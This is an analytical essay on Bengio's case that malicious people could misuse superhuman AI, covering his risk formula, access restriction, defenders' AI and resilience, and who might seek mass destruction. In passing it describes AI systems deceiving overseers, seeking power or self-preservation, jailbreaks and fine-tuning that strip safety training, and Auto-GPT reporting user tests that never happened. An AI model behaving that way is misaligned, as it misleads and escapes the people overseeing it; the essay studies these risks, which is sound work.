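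In June Bengio relaxed the demanding standard set by premises 1 to 3. He called an AI superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, and "superdangerous" if it would also be a serious threat to humanity when given the wrong goals. The skills he had in mind were strategy, persuasion, inventing new technology, and coding and hacking. He wrote that an AI could be catastrophic without being better than humans at everything, since even a virus could destroy humanity. An AI that was good with language but bad at controlling robots could manipulate or pay people to act for it. So someone who doubts that machines will ever surpass humans in every respect still has to answer the rest of the argument.

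Premise 5 covers two kinds of people. Bengio first describes a builder with the skills and money to make a rogue AI. Later in the same section, he describes a hacker who only writes a page of instructions for a model that someone else trained. There may be a few thousand such builders and many millions of such hackers. Bengio's comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest for the hacker. A bomb requires rare materials and great expertise, and destroys one city, whereas anyone can download software, and people who cannot program can give instructions to a language model.

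### Why a safe design is not enough

One possible way out is to build AI that has no goals. Bengio had proposed this himself in *AI Scientists*, the post he published just before *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. His "AI Scientist" is a neural network that reads all the available data and generates theories to explain them. Several theories usually fit the same data, so the network produces each one with a probability that depends on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. This approximates P(theory | data), the probability of a theory given the data. The network doesn't plan, act or run experiments, so it has no goals that need to be aligned.

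A second network, trained by the first, answers questions. It averages the answers each theory would give, with more weight on the more probable theories, which approximates P(answer | question, data). Used only to answer questions, it is an oracle. But a user can also ask it how to achieve a goal and include fresh measurements from the world in the question, and the answer is then the next action to take. If a program carries out the action, takes new measurements and asks again, the oracle has become an agent, which is why Bengio called the second network the "AI Agent".

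In the June FAQ, Bengio was confident that researchers could build superhuman oracles that were safe and useful, but he wrote that it would not be difficult to turn one into an agent by adding a wrapper. Tallinn had made the same point in 2011, but Bengio could now cite an example from that spring, Auto-GPT. He concluded that a recipe for safe AI is not enough, because society also has to prevent people from ignoring it.

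Bengio's design offers slightly more protection than this suggests. A thief who stole only the AI Scientist would still have to train the second network, which is much harder than writing BabyAGI's 105 lines of code. But most customers want their questions answered, so companies would probably sell the oracle. Bengio also suggested using such a system as a check on other AI. It would estimate the probability that an action causes major harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a very low threshold. Developers could build this check into their own agents, but someone writing a malicious wrapper would leave it out.

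### Malicious use or rogue AI

In June 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues described the same danger in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* but classified it differently. They divided catastrophic risks into four groups by cause: intentional (malicious use), structural (the race between companies and countries), accidental (organisational failures) and internal ("rogue AIs", where the risk comes from the AI system itself). Agents that people release on purpose appear in the malicious use chapter, under the heading "Unleashing AI Agents", between the sections on bioterrorism and propaganda.

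That section starts by distinguishing tools from agents, and gives ChaosGPT as an example of an agent that somebody gave a dangerous goal. Hendrycks and colleagues then go further than Bengio did in "Genocidal Humans". They argue that an advanced agent could cause mass destruction if somebody simply released it to act without human control, even if nobody told it to harm anyone. They list several groups who might want to do this, some of them well-intentioned.

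Hendrycks and colleagues' chapter on rogue AIs covers loss of control, in which agents exploit loopholes in a badly specified goal, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive their overseers. They call these mechanisms more speculative than the threat from malicious people, which they treat as permanent. They don't entirely separate rogue AI from malicious use, since they also write that malicious actors could create rogue AIs intentionally. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* likewise summarises Bengio's post under the title of rogue AI, and lists malicious humans first among the reasons why an AI's goals might conflict with humanity's.

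The classification affects who has to be stopped. If the danger is malicious use, the people to stop are outsiders, such as customers, thieves and anyone who downloads a model, and a developer can protect the public by keeping its best models away from them. If the danger is loss of control, the person to stop is the developer, who may be well-meaning and law-abiding, and background checks on customers would not help. Bengio's definition ignores intent and so covers everyone who could build or run such a system. A country would therefore need to guard against both terrorists and careless companies. Hendrycks and colleagues add that if access is restricted, the few people who still have it could use AI to entrench their own power.

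### The formula

Bengio's FAQ opens with a poll. He asked readers to estimate the probability of four statements, all on the assumption that governments make no relevant changes to regulation:

- PA is the probability that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- PB is the probability, if A is true, that someone on Earth will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
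- PC is the probability, if A is true, that someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- PD is the probability that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe if A is true and B or C happens.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle part is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. It equals 1 minus (1 − PB) × (1 − PC), the probability that neither happens. The last part is the probability that the defences fail.

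If, for example, PA, PB and PC are all 0.5 and PD is 0.8, the chance that B or C happens is 0.75, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5 per cent. If researchers solved alignment completely, PC would fall to zero, but malicious users would still pose a 5 per cent risk, only a third less than the original total. Raising PD from 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce the risk more, because it would halve the total whatever the other values. Premise 8, which Bengio left without an argument in May, therefore corresponds to one of the most important numbers in the June version. He expected safe AI to help with defence but did not want to rely on that alone.

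The formula treats B and C as independent, but they may not be. If both would happen in exactly the same circumstances, the chance that at least one happens is 0.5 and the risk falls to 5 per cent. If each would happen only where the other does not, the risk rises to 10 per cent.

Bengio also advised readers who were unsure of the four probabilities to average the whole product over the values they found plausible. This can give a considerably different answer from multiplying the average probabilities. Suppose two experts agree that PB and PC are 0.5. The optimist puts PA at 0.1 and PD at 0.98, which gives a risk of 0.15 per cent. The pessimist puts PA at 0.9 and PD at 0.62, which gives about 26 per cent. Their estimates of PA and PD average 0.5 and 0.8, as before, and using those averages gives 7.5 per cent. The average of their two answers is higher, about 13 per cent, because the person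 who expects superhuman AI soon also expects the defences to be weak.

Statement B is easier to satisfy than the phrase "genocidal humans" suggests. It requires someone to give an AI an instruction that would be catastrophic if carried out, but that person doesn't have to mean it. A superhuman ChaosGPT would count even if its creator intended it as a joke. B could also cover a general who orders an AI to win a war at any cost, and Bengio mentions military victory as a goal that might override the avoidance of harm. An estimate of PB based only on how many people want to kill everyone would therefore be too low.

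### How much restricting access helps

Bengio added in brackets that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost the same factor. Whether this is right depends on how many people have access to begin with. In his July testimony to the US Senate, Bengio (2023) listed access first among four factors that governments can influence.

The formula for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual gives PB for a single year as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is now the number of people with access and *p* is each person's independent chance of trying to cause a catastrophe that year. The table shows how a thousandfold cut in *N* changes PB when *p* is one in a million, a value chosen only for illustration.

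| People with access | PB before the cut | PB after the cut | Reduction in PB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, cut to 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% | about 950-fold |
| 1 million, cut to 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | about 630-fold |
| 10 million, cut to 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% | about 100-fold |
| 1 billion, cut to 1 million | almost 100% | 63% | about 1.6-fold |

Bengio's remark is nearly exact in the first row but badly wrong in the last. While *Np* is small, PB is roughly equal to *Np*, so cutting *N* reduces PB proportionally. Once *Np* is well above 1, an attempt is almost certain, and much of the cut is wasted on reducing the expected number of attackers from, say, 1,000 to one.

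The same limit applies when more people gain access. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people able to make the pathogen. They put that number at about 30,000 and write that AI could raise both the number and the chance by orders of magnitude. If *p* is one in a million, 30,000 people give a chance of about 3 per cent a year. A hundred times as many people give a chance of about 95 per cent, only 32 times as high.

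These figures are for one year, and the risk accumulates. Over ten years, 10,000 people with access have the same chance of producing an attacker as 100,000 people have in one year, about 9.5 per cent. Ten million people would be virtually certain to produce one in that time, so cutting access from ten million to 10,000 reduces PB only about tenfold.

The total risk also depends on accidents. In the first example, a thousandfold cut in access would reduce PB from 0.5 to about 0.0007. If PC stayed at 0.5, because the companies that kept their access were the ones most likely to make a mistake, the total risk would fall only from 7.5 per cent to about 5 per cent. Bengio's remark requires PC to fall as well. It probably would, since fewer people would be making mistakes, but mistakes are likely to be more common than malice. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would make a catastrophic mistake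 in a given year. With 100,000 people, B or C is almost certain, and with 100 people the chance is about 1 per cent. Cutting access a thousandfold would then reduce the chance of B or C only about a hundredfold, even in the case where the cut worked best against malicious people alone.

The formula makes restricting access look less useful than it is, because PD is a single number and so ten attacks count as no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that each attack had its own 20 per cent chance of getting past the defences. Ten million people with access would produce about ten attacks a year, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 86 per cent. With 10,000 people it would be about 0.2 per cent. The reduction is more than 400-fold, compared with 100-fold in the table, because when the defences might hold against the first attacker, stopping the second and third also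 lowers the risk. Independence is a strong assumption here too, since a defence that fails against one attacker may fail against all of them for the same reason, or defenders may repair it after the first attack.

Every calculation so far also assumes that *p* is the same for everyone. A developer would do better than the table suggests if it screened its customers well enough to exclude the most dangerous people first, and worse if malicious people were more determined than everyone else to get access.

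### Would the AI obey a malicious builder?

Claim 3 assumes that alignment is difficult, but the section on genocidal humans assumes an AI that does what such a person tells it. Bengio seems to need both assumptions, yet if large teams of researchers cannot get an AI to pursue the goals they intend, a lone builder with a murderous goal should have trouble too.

The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this tension in *Misalignment or misuse?* for AI that surpasses humans in virtually every intellectual task. People who cannot control such a system cannot use it to carry out a plan, such as setting up a dictatorship. A misaligned system might take over by itself, and an aligned one might help its owners take over, so work that reduces one danger seems to increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that this is a real tradeoff but not a strict dilemma, because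 alignment comes in degrees and an AI can be aligned with different groups of people.

The second point removes much of the tension. As evidence that safeguards fail, Bengio cited users jailbreaking ChatGPT. A jailbroken model is misaligned from OpenAI's point of view, because it does something the company trained it not to do, but it is following the user's instructions well. Alignment in Claim 2 is much harder, because the AI's goals have to include everything that humanity needs, whereas a malicious builder needs only an AI that follows one order and ignores everything else. Bengio also points out that researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, which is how the same methods can train a system to focus entirely on winning at Go.

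Bengio's direct answer is brief. In Claim 1, he writes that almost anyone could dictate a nefarious goal to an AI that understands language, even if the goal is "imperfectly understood by the AI". Whether imperfect understanding is enough depends on what the person wants. Someone who wants mass death would accept many outcomes. An agent that took an order to destroy humanity as an order to destroy its cities would still cause a catastrophe. But someone who wants to rule a country, collect a ransom or kill one group and spare another needs the agent to get the details right and to stop when told. An agent that only roughly understands its orders is nearly as dangerous to that person as to everybody else. The tension doesn't arise for people who want to release an agent and let it do as it likes, because they aren't asking for obedience.

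The answer also requires the agent to be competent at whatever it thinks its goal is. A weak agent that misunderstands an order will usually do nothing important. It might write a story about the end of the world, or report that it had finished, as Auto-GPT did after user tests that never took place. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that most misaligned goals would be bad for humanity if the agent were very powerful, because humans need very specific conditions to flourish and few goals would preserve them. Bengio's answer therefore works best when the order is broad and destructive and the agent is so capable that almost anything it pursued would do great damage. It is much less convincing for an agent only somewhat better than a skilled person, because the agent's mistakes might well ruin the plan.

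The kind of alignment that misuse requires also depends on how long the plan takes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match a person's now, from dynamic alignment, in which they still match after the person's goals change. A campaign that lasts for months and needs new orders along the way requires dynamic alignment. A single act requires the AI to cooperate only once, and one act by a very powerful AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They regard this as the worst of both worlds, since such an AI would be obedient enough for catastrophic misuse but not aligned enough to rule out a takeover of its own.

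Even if most malicious builders fail to control their agents, enough may try that at least one succeeds. Suppose that only one in ten gets an agent to obey. With ten million people who have access and *p* at one in a million, about ten would try each year, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent. With 100,000 people, the chance would be about 1 per cent, down from 9.5 per cent if every attempt succeeded. The difficulty of alignment is therefore good protection only when few people have access. Some of the failures would be dangerous too. If a builder ordered an attack but got an agent that pursued its own survival, the risk would move from PB to PC and remain in the total.

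The protection is also likely to weaken, because malicious builders can use other people's work on alignment. Companies make models helpful by training them on people's ratings of their answers, and a builder with access to the weights can use the same method with different ratings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a small amount of further training can undo a model's earlier safety training. They also cite Bai and colleagues' 2022 paper on constitutional AI, a method in which a language model supplies the ratings instead of people. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that by making it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, they had also made it easier to train "pernicious systems".

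## Mid-2023: the objection that defenders would have AI too

Research that helps a malicious builder control an agent also helps everyone else control theirs. Within weeks of Bengio's May post, readers objected that he was comparing a superhuman agent with the humanity of 2023. They argued that by the time anyone can build such an agent, other people will have AI that is as good or nearly as good, and will be running far more of it. A hostile agent would have to defeat those systems as well as the people who use them.

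The objection concerns PD, the chance in Bengio's formula that the defences hold. He counted only "existing defensive measures", which leaves out any defence built with the new AI. But if a midsize company could afford a superhuman AI, so could a bank, a hospital group or a health ministry, and PD could be far higher than his wording suggests. Someone making this objection can accept that agents are easy to build and that somebody will build a destructive one, and still think the risk is small.

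Bengio needs at least one further premise to answer this objection. It could be that nobody can build an AI trustworthy enough to put in charge of defence, that destroying things takes less intelligence than protecting them, or that defenders will act too late because careful people hold back or the technology develops too fast.

### More people and more money

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio. On 22 June 2023 they argued opposite sides of the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. In an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, recorded before the debate, LeCun agreed that bad actors were a legitimate concern, but said that they had been one since the invention of technology and that people had always found countermeasures. He said good people are "considerably more numerous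 and well-funded", so they would have the more powerful AI. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a summary of the event, reports that he put the overall risk at about the same level as an asteroid wiping out humanity.

LeCun's example was social media, where companies use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. This example favours defenders because the company owns the platform, can inspect every post, and can still delete a post the next day if it misses it at first.

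The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument on 6 June in a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*). He dismissed four common fears about AI but accepted a fifth, that AI would make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He also accepted that nobody could keep AI from them, because it consists of mathematics and code and is already everywhere. He therefore granted Bengio's premise about access but rejected the conclusion. He proposed enforcing existing laws, which already forbid hacking and bioweapons, and using AI for cyberdefence, biological defence and finding terrorists. Enforcing laws would do little against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the people whom no punishment deters, so Andreessen's argument depends almost entirely on the defensive uses of AI.

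Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who was on LeCun's side in the debate, relied less on defenders having AI. She told The Hub that a bad actor was the only plausible route to an existential threat, but she didn't believe in it, partly because an attacker would have to get through so many layers of institutions and technology. Max Tegmark, the physicist on Bengio's side, pointed to mass shooters in the United States. He said many of them want to kill as many people as possible and would probably ask a superintelligent AI to do that. His example supports the premise that some people would want to use AI this way, but it does not show that the AI would get past the layers Mitchell described.

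### Drexler's well-prepared world

Eric Drexler had made a more detailed version of the argument four years earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing range of services, such as translation and engineering design, which people could use to strengthen their security before anyone built a dangerous agent. He wrote that a "well-prepared world" with security resources at a superintelligent level "need not be vulnerable" to a later takeover by superintelligent agents.

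He based this on a distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers. A supercapability is an ability enormous by present standards. A superpower, a term Drexler took from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so only one agent at a time can have a particular superpower. An agent might hack far better than any human and still have no superpower, because other systems could hack just as well. Developers can also run many instances of any design, so the defenders could be using copies of the agent's own software.

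Drexler described four steps towards such a world:

1. AI systems compete in advance, with a red team designing attacks and a blue team designing defences. The simulations can deliberately favour the attackers in what they assume about physics, while giving the defenders far larger resources.
2. Defenders deploy the measures that survive this competition, with resources to spare, before anyone needs them.
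3. They watch physical activity closely enough to put an upper limit on what any untrusted actor could do.
4. They step in to forestall threats. Crude measures would require harsh restrictions on everyone, and better ones could be milder.

Drexler called this an abstract sketch and set aside the question of how rival powers would agree to it. The third step is uncomfortably close to the surveillance Bostrom described for a world of easy nukes, though it is aimed at dangerous physical capabilities. Above all, Drexler claimed safety only for a world that has prepared, and he assumed that nobody would oppose the preparation. He also listed bad actors among the risks of his scheme.

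### Bengio's replies

In his June FAQ, Bengio agreed that AI could help defend against misused or rogue systems, for example by detecting pathogens, tracking fraud and securing computers. But he thought this would probably require safe and aligned AI, and far more research into how to build it. Without that research, defenders must choose between a weaker system they can trust and a stronger one they can't, while someone who wants to cause destruction can use the stronger one. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, a short explainer, calls the defenders' disadvantage an alignment tax.

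LeCun's interview with The Hub gives this reply some support. He said that systems like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and that he expected a more controllable kind of AI to replace them within five years. He had a design in mind, but nobody had built it, so by his own account the good people did not yet have a safe version of the powerful AI they were supposed to use.

How much this matters depends on the job. If a model finds a flaw in a program and proposes a fix, engineers can test the fix without trusting the model. Drexler held that people could design and run security services with AI's help without first solving alignment. Trust matters much more when the defence has to act faster than people can check it. A system authorised to disconnect power stations at any moment would be dangerous if it were misaligned or an attacker took control of it.

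Bengio was most worried about a sudden jump in AI capability. He accepted that a large and diverse set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" should help to counter a rogue one. But someone might find a better algorithm that, with existing data and computing power, produced a system far more capable than any other. In Drexler's terms, its owners would have a superpower. Bengio compared having such a system to holding dynamite, and wanted a committee of carefully trained people to decide what to ask it first.

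This answers the objection, but it changes who poses the danger. If the jump needs the massive computing resources Bengio described, the first people to have the new system will work for a large company or a government. A malicious customer or a hacker who downloads a model would normally get it later, after defenders had it too. The jump is therefore a reason to worry about theft, careless leaders and insiders, but a much weaker reason to think wide access is dangerous, unless the new algorithm needs little enough computing power for almost anyone to run it.

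Some people doubted that such a jump would come without warning. Drexler observed that large successes and failures rarely come before smaller ones. For example, small aircraft crashed before large ones did, and low-power nuclear chain reactions preceded the bomb. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that annoying and arrogant machines would appear long before malevolent ones. But Drexler also allowed that change could be faster than ever before if existing hardware was already powerful enough for broadly superhuman AI. He thought one group's private tools might then get far ahead of everyone else's.

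Bengio also argued that existing defences are the wrong kind. Protection against crime developed to stop humans, and computer security to stop a single piece of code carefully written by a person, but an AI could launch a huge variety of attacks at once. He wanted more research on defences, controls on who can order synthetic DNA, and, as a last resort, a safe superhuman AI run by an international organisation to protect people from rogue ones. His imaginary sceptic replied that secrecy would slow down the good AI as well. Bengio answered that rogue groups working in secret would probably have less money and fewer top scientists. This is LeCun's argument about numbers, used here to support restricting access.

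### Four conditions

The outcome of an attack depends on how much computing power the attacker and defender each have, how fast damage spreads compared with repairs, whether the attacker needs to succeed only once, and whether defences are in place in time. Neither side of the debate is therefore right about attacks in general. An agent might attack software or use an engineered pathogen, and these two attacks differ on all four factors.

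| Condition | Attack on software | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Relative computing power | Very important, because both sides search the same code | Helps with design, but then laboratories, factories and clinics set the pace |
| Attack against repair | Spreads in minutes; a fix takes hours on some machines and years on others | Spreads over weeks; a vaccine takes months |
| Is one success enough? | Rarely, if owners can restore their systems | Possibly, because it spreads by itself |
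| Deployment in time | A fix costs almost nothing to copy | People need treatment or protective equipment one by one |

LeCun's argument is strongest when applied to computing power, but even a large advantage may not be decisive. Suppose attackers and defenders search a program at random for serious flaws, and the defenders have 99 times the computing power and immediately fix whatever they find. They will find any given flaw first 99 per cent of the time. If the program has 100 such flaws and both sides search until all are found, the chance that the attackers find at least one first is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. If the defenders have 999 times the computing power, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. It also falls to about 10 per cent if their advantage stays at 99 times but the program has only ten flaws.

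Defenders can do better than this, because they can search a program for flaws before releasing it, when attackers may not have a copy. In principle they can also remove whole classes of flaw. Drexler pointed to seL4, an operating system with mathematically provable security guarantees, but nobody can rewrite the human body to that standard.

Defenders' speed matters most against a pathogen. If infections double every four days and a vaccine takes 100 days to stop the spread, one infection becomes 2^25, or about 34 million. If AI helps cut the delay to 60 days, the number is 2^15, or about 33,000, roughly a thousand times lower. But an attacker who infects 1,000 people at the start instead of one cancels nearly all of that gain. Real epidemics slow down as people recover or stay at home, so these figures are too high, though a head start would still matter.

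Malicious code and the fix for it can both spread much faster than a disease, but persuading everyone to install the fix is slow. The worst case is what Schneier calls a class break, in which one discovery defeats every system of the same kind. He worried about AI and robots in particular because they are open to class breaks and act directly on the physical world. The defenders' own AI has the same problem. If a million defensive agents are copies of one model, a trick that works on one may work on all of them, and outnumbering the attacker would then help little. That may be why Bengio and Drexler wanted the defending systems to be diverse.

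If one success is enough, the defence has to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose there are ten attempts a year for ten years. For a 99 per cent chance that all 100 fail, each must have no more than about a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. A defence that failed once in a hundred attempts would be adequate against attacks that close a hospital for a week, but not against potential pandemics, because it would probably let through at least one. Four of Mitchell's layers, if they were independent and each stopped nine attempts out of ten, would together let through one in 10,000. A person planning a biological attack, for example, has to obtain materials, make the pathogen, and release it without being caught, and may fail at any stage. But the layers may not be independent against an agent that can study all four and look for a single plan that avoids them.

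Timing can be put into a rough formula. Suppose stopping an attack requires AI *r* times as capable as the AI needed to carry it out, the best AI doubles in capability every *D* months, and defenders take *d* months to put their defences in place. They will be ready *D* × log₂ *r* + *d* months after the best AI first becomes able to carry out the attack. If attackers gain access to that AI *L* months after the leading companies have it, the defenders are in time only if

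*L* ≥ *D* × log₂ *r* + *d*.

If defence takes twice the capability, and the doubling time *D* and installation time *d* are both six months, defenders need 12 months. The Singapore Consensus put the lag *L* of open-weight models at 3 to 12 months. With a 12-month lag, defenders would be ready just in time, and with a 3-month lag they would be exposed for nine months. Capability isn't really a single number, but the formula shows why faster progress isn't enough to protect defenders who are slow to install their defences. Faster progress shortens *D* but not *d*, which for a hospital is the time it takes to replace its equipment. A company can lengthen *L* by giving its newest model to defenders first.

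For software, *r* may be close to or even below 1, since defenders can change the source code. For pathogens it is probably higher. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* points out that infecting people may be much easier than curing them. The objection is strong for well-maintained software and much weaker for a contagious pathogen. The best defense against a pathogen may be to stop the attacker before anyone is infected, for instance with Bengio's controls on synthetic DNA, which don't depend on who has the better AI.

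### Resilience, 2025 and 2026

More recent versions of the objection rely less on defenders stopping every attack and more on their recovering from attacks that succeed. *Into the next generation of digital protection AI resiliency* (2025), an article on communications networks, still concludes that the practical remedy for "bad-actor AI is good-actor AI", but it adds standards for backup capacity and recovery, and a "kill-switch" under human control. Backup capacity is useful because an attacker then has to succeed several times instead of once. The kill-switch is less convincing against a malicious user, who has no reason to connect one. Bengio noted in 2023 that software is easy to copy and that people who depend on a system may resist switching it off.

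The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most prominent version of this objection. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. A later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, replies to a writer who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far, but thought that the cyber and biological risks justified limits on what companies can release. The essay sets out the drawbacks of such limits, proposes ways to improve resilience without them, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience.

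They founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026 to work on these problems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They write that resilience is the most neglected of these and "must become central". This position is more cautious than LeCun's or Andreessen's, since a society that can absorb attacks and recover does not need its defenders always to have the better AI.

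Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. That would slow attackers who need laboratories, materials and accomplices, but it would also slow defenders. A water company has to find the money, train its staff and replace old equipment before better AI protects it, while a lone attacker has no organisation to change. If they are right, *d* will be long. This may be the best argument for starting early, and they do say that institutions need serious reform.

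Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reported that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience in the age of AI", and that British searches for "AI resilience" had risen by 4,500 per cent in a year. Neither figure measures how many defences are in place.

Critics reject the starting point. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and calls governance and progress on alignment urgent. The dispute matters because resilience depends on enough of society surviving to recover. Resilience is a good defense against a blackout or a wave of fraud, but it would help little against a pathogen that kills most of the people who would rebuild.

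### What would change their minds

When The Hub asked LeCun what he would have to see to become concerned, he did not name anything. He talked about why his old friend Geoffrey Hinton had become worried, and disagreed that intelligent systems necessarily want to dominate. His argument would be seriously undermined, though, if a small group with ordinary access to AI defeated well-funded defenders who had better AI and enough time to prepare. A successful attack on a neglected system would be much weaker evidence, because it would show only that nobody had defended it. Mitchell asked whether AI gives people some new and incredibly powerful way to destroy humanity, so a credible demonstration of one should strongly affect her view.

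Bengio said that society has a chance to adapt if AI's intelligence grows slowly enough, and that access need not be limited once systems are demonstrably safe. So steady progress and a convincing demonstration of safety should reassure him, but a jump that surprised even the leading companies should not. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development, how fast organisations adopt it and what holds them back. Evidence that AI was improving itself quickly while hospitals and utilities barely changed would count against relying on resilience alone.

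Years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If 300 attacks all fail, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a success rate above about 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attacks, all by attackers as capable as the next one. Nobody can wait for a record like that with a pathogen. Drexler's contests between red and blue teams are the nearest substitute. A loss for the blue team reveals a real weakness, but how much reassurance a win provides depends on how good the red team was.

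## Late 2023: how many people would want to cause mass destruction

This kind of catastrophe requires an attacker, no matter how good the defenders are. Bengio's sixth premise is that at least one person with access to a capable AI will want to cause a catastrophe and will try to. Neither he nor Bostrom, who called such people the "apocalyptic residual", had counted them.

### Who would press the button

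In 2016 Émile Torres complained that people who study threats to human survival wrote a lot about weapons and very little about who would use them. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) compares two worlds. In the first, nearly everybody has access to weapons that could destroy the world, but everybody is peaceful. In the second, there is only one such weapon and only a quarter of the population can reach it, but the people are psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous.

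Torres then ruled out most of the groups people usually worry about. Terrorists with political aims nearly always need humanity to go on existing. The Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland, and would have gained nothing by destroying the people who live there. Islamic State wants to rule the Middle East. North Korea's leaders may want conquest, but they would lose control of their own territory in a nuclear winter.

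A longer paper from the same year, Torres's *Agential Risks* (2016), turned this into a test. Somebody who wants human extinction has to be willing to die (suicidal) and want everyone else to die too (omnicidal). Torres found groups that met one condition but no notable group that met both. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves but attacked nobody else. Aum Shinrikyo expected a world war that its own members would survive.

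Torres thought that four kinds of people might still press a "doomsday button" if they had one:

- Apocalyptic believers think that the world must end before a better one can begin.
- Some radical environmentalists think that the rest of nature would be better off without humans.
- Negative utilitarians hold that morality consists of reducing suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to recommend killing everybody, since the dead do not suffer.
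- Idiosyncratic actors have a private grievance, and some of them, such as school shooters, want to kill as many people as possible before they die.

Torres considered the idiosyncratic actors especially worrying because there are probably more of them than of any other kind. The two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 had also built bombs that failed to explode but could have killed all 488 people in the cafeteria. Torres thought the pair would have pressed the button. That is a guess, but the bombs show that they wanted to kill far more people than they did.

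The 2016 test is stricter than Bengio's premise, which requires only that somebody want to destroy humanity or part of it. Torres's *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) later distinguished four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Only the last requires the attacker to want everyone dead. A movement that hoped to kill a billion enemies and rule the survivors would fail the 2016 test but still satisfy Bengio's premise.

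Torres also calculated the chance that someone would press a doomsday button by accident. If 500 of the ten billion people on Earth had such a button, and each had a 1 per cent chance of accidentally pressing it in a given decade, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. This supports the premise less strongly than it seems to, because the rate for malice would be much lower. At one in a million per person per year, the illustrative value used earlier for Bengio's formula, the same 500 people would give a chance of about 0.5 per cent per decade.

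The calculation also assumes that the 500 people make their mistakes independently. If they all had the same training and the same faulty button, they might all go wrong in the same circumstances, and in the extreme case the chance of any mistake would be 1 per cent instead of 99. Torres used the calculation to argue that error could be a greater threat than terror once dangerous technology is widespread. It illustrates that point well, but it doesn't estimate how many people want a catastrophe.

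### Why a group is harder to find than a person

In August, two months after Bengio's FAQ, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) published *Existential Terrorism*, the most careful treatment of the question. They asked whether terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. Both study terrorism and unconventional weapons, and they wrote that they approached the idea with "a healthy dose of scepticism".

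On individuals they agree with Bengio. With eight billion people alive, they think a few will almost certainly conclude that killing everyone would solve their problems or serve their ambitions. They are reassured by what such a person can do alone, which is very little. It is much easier for several people working together, and in most cases all of them would have to want the same thing. People join violent groups because of a relative, a lover or a taste for excitement, but few would accept the end of the world for those reasons. The group therefore needs an ideology that its members can share, and few ideologies lead that far. Kallenborn and Ackerman name three:

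1. *Cathartic utopianism* is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. It is dangerous only in its active form, since many believers are content to wait for God or aliens to do the destroying.
2. *Extreme environmentalism* is the belief that humanity, or at least civilisation, must go so that other species can flourish.
3. *Strong negative utilitarianism* is the view that Smart described. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman had not yet seen any violent group or individual explicitly adopt it.

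Such groups are rare, but some have existed. In the 1970s a Chicago group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of enlightened revolutionaries. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* mentions RISE and describes such motives as "by no means common among terrorists".

Kallenborn and Ackerman then describe three ways terrorism could lead to disaster. In an existential attack, terrorists try to destroy humanity directly, for instance with an engineered germ, or trick nuclear states into doing it for them. In a spoiler attack, they sabotage something that protects humanity, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid or the safeguards on a superhuman AI. Systemic harm is a side effect of terrorism with smaller aims, so it can end in a catastrophe the terrorists didn't want. In one example, a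 government hunting a terrorist group hastily removes the safeguards from its own superintelligence, which becomes a greater threat than the group.

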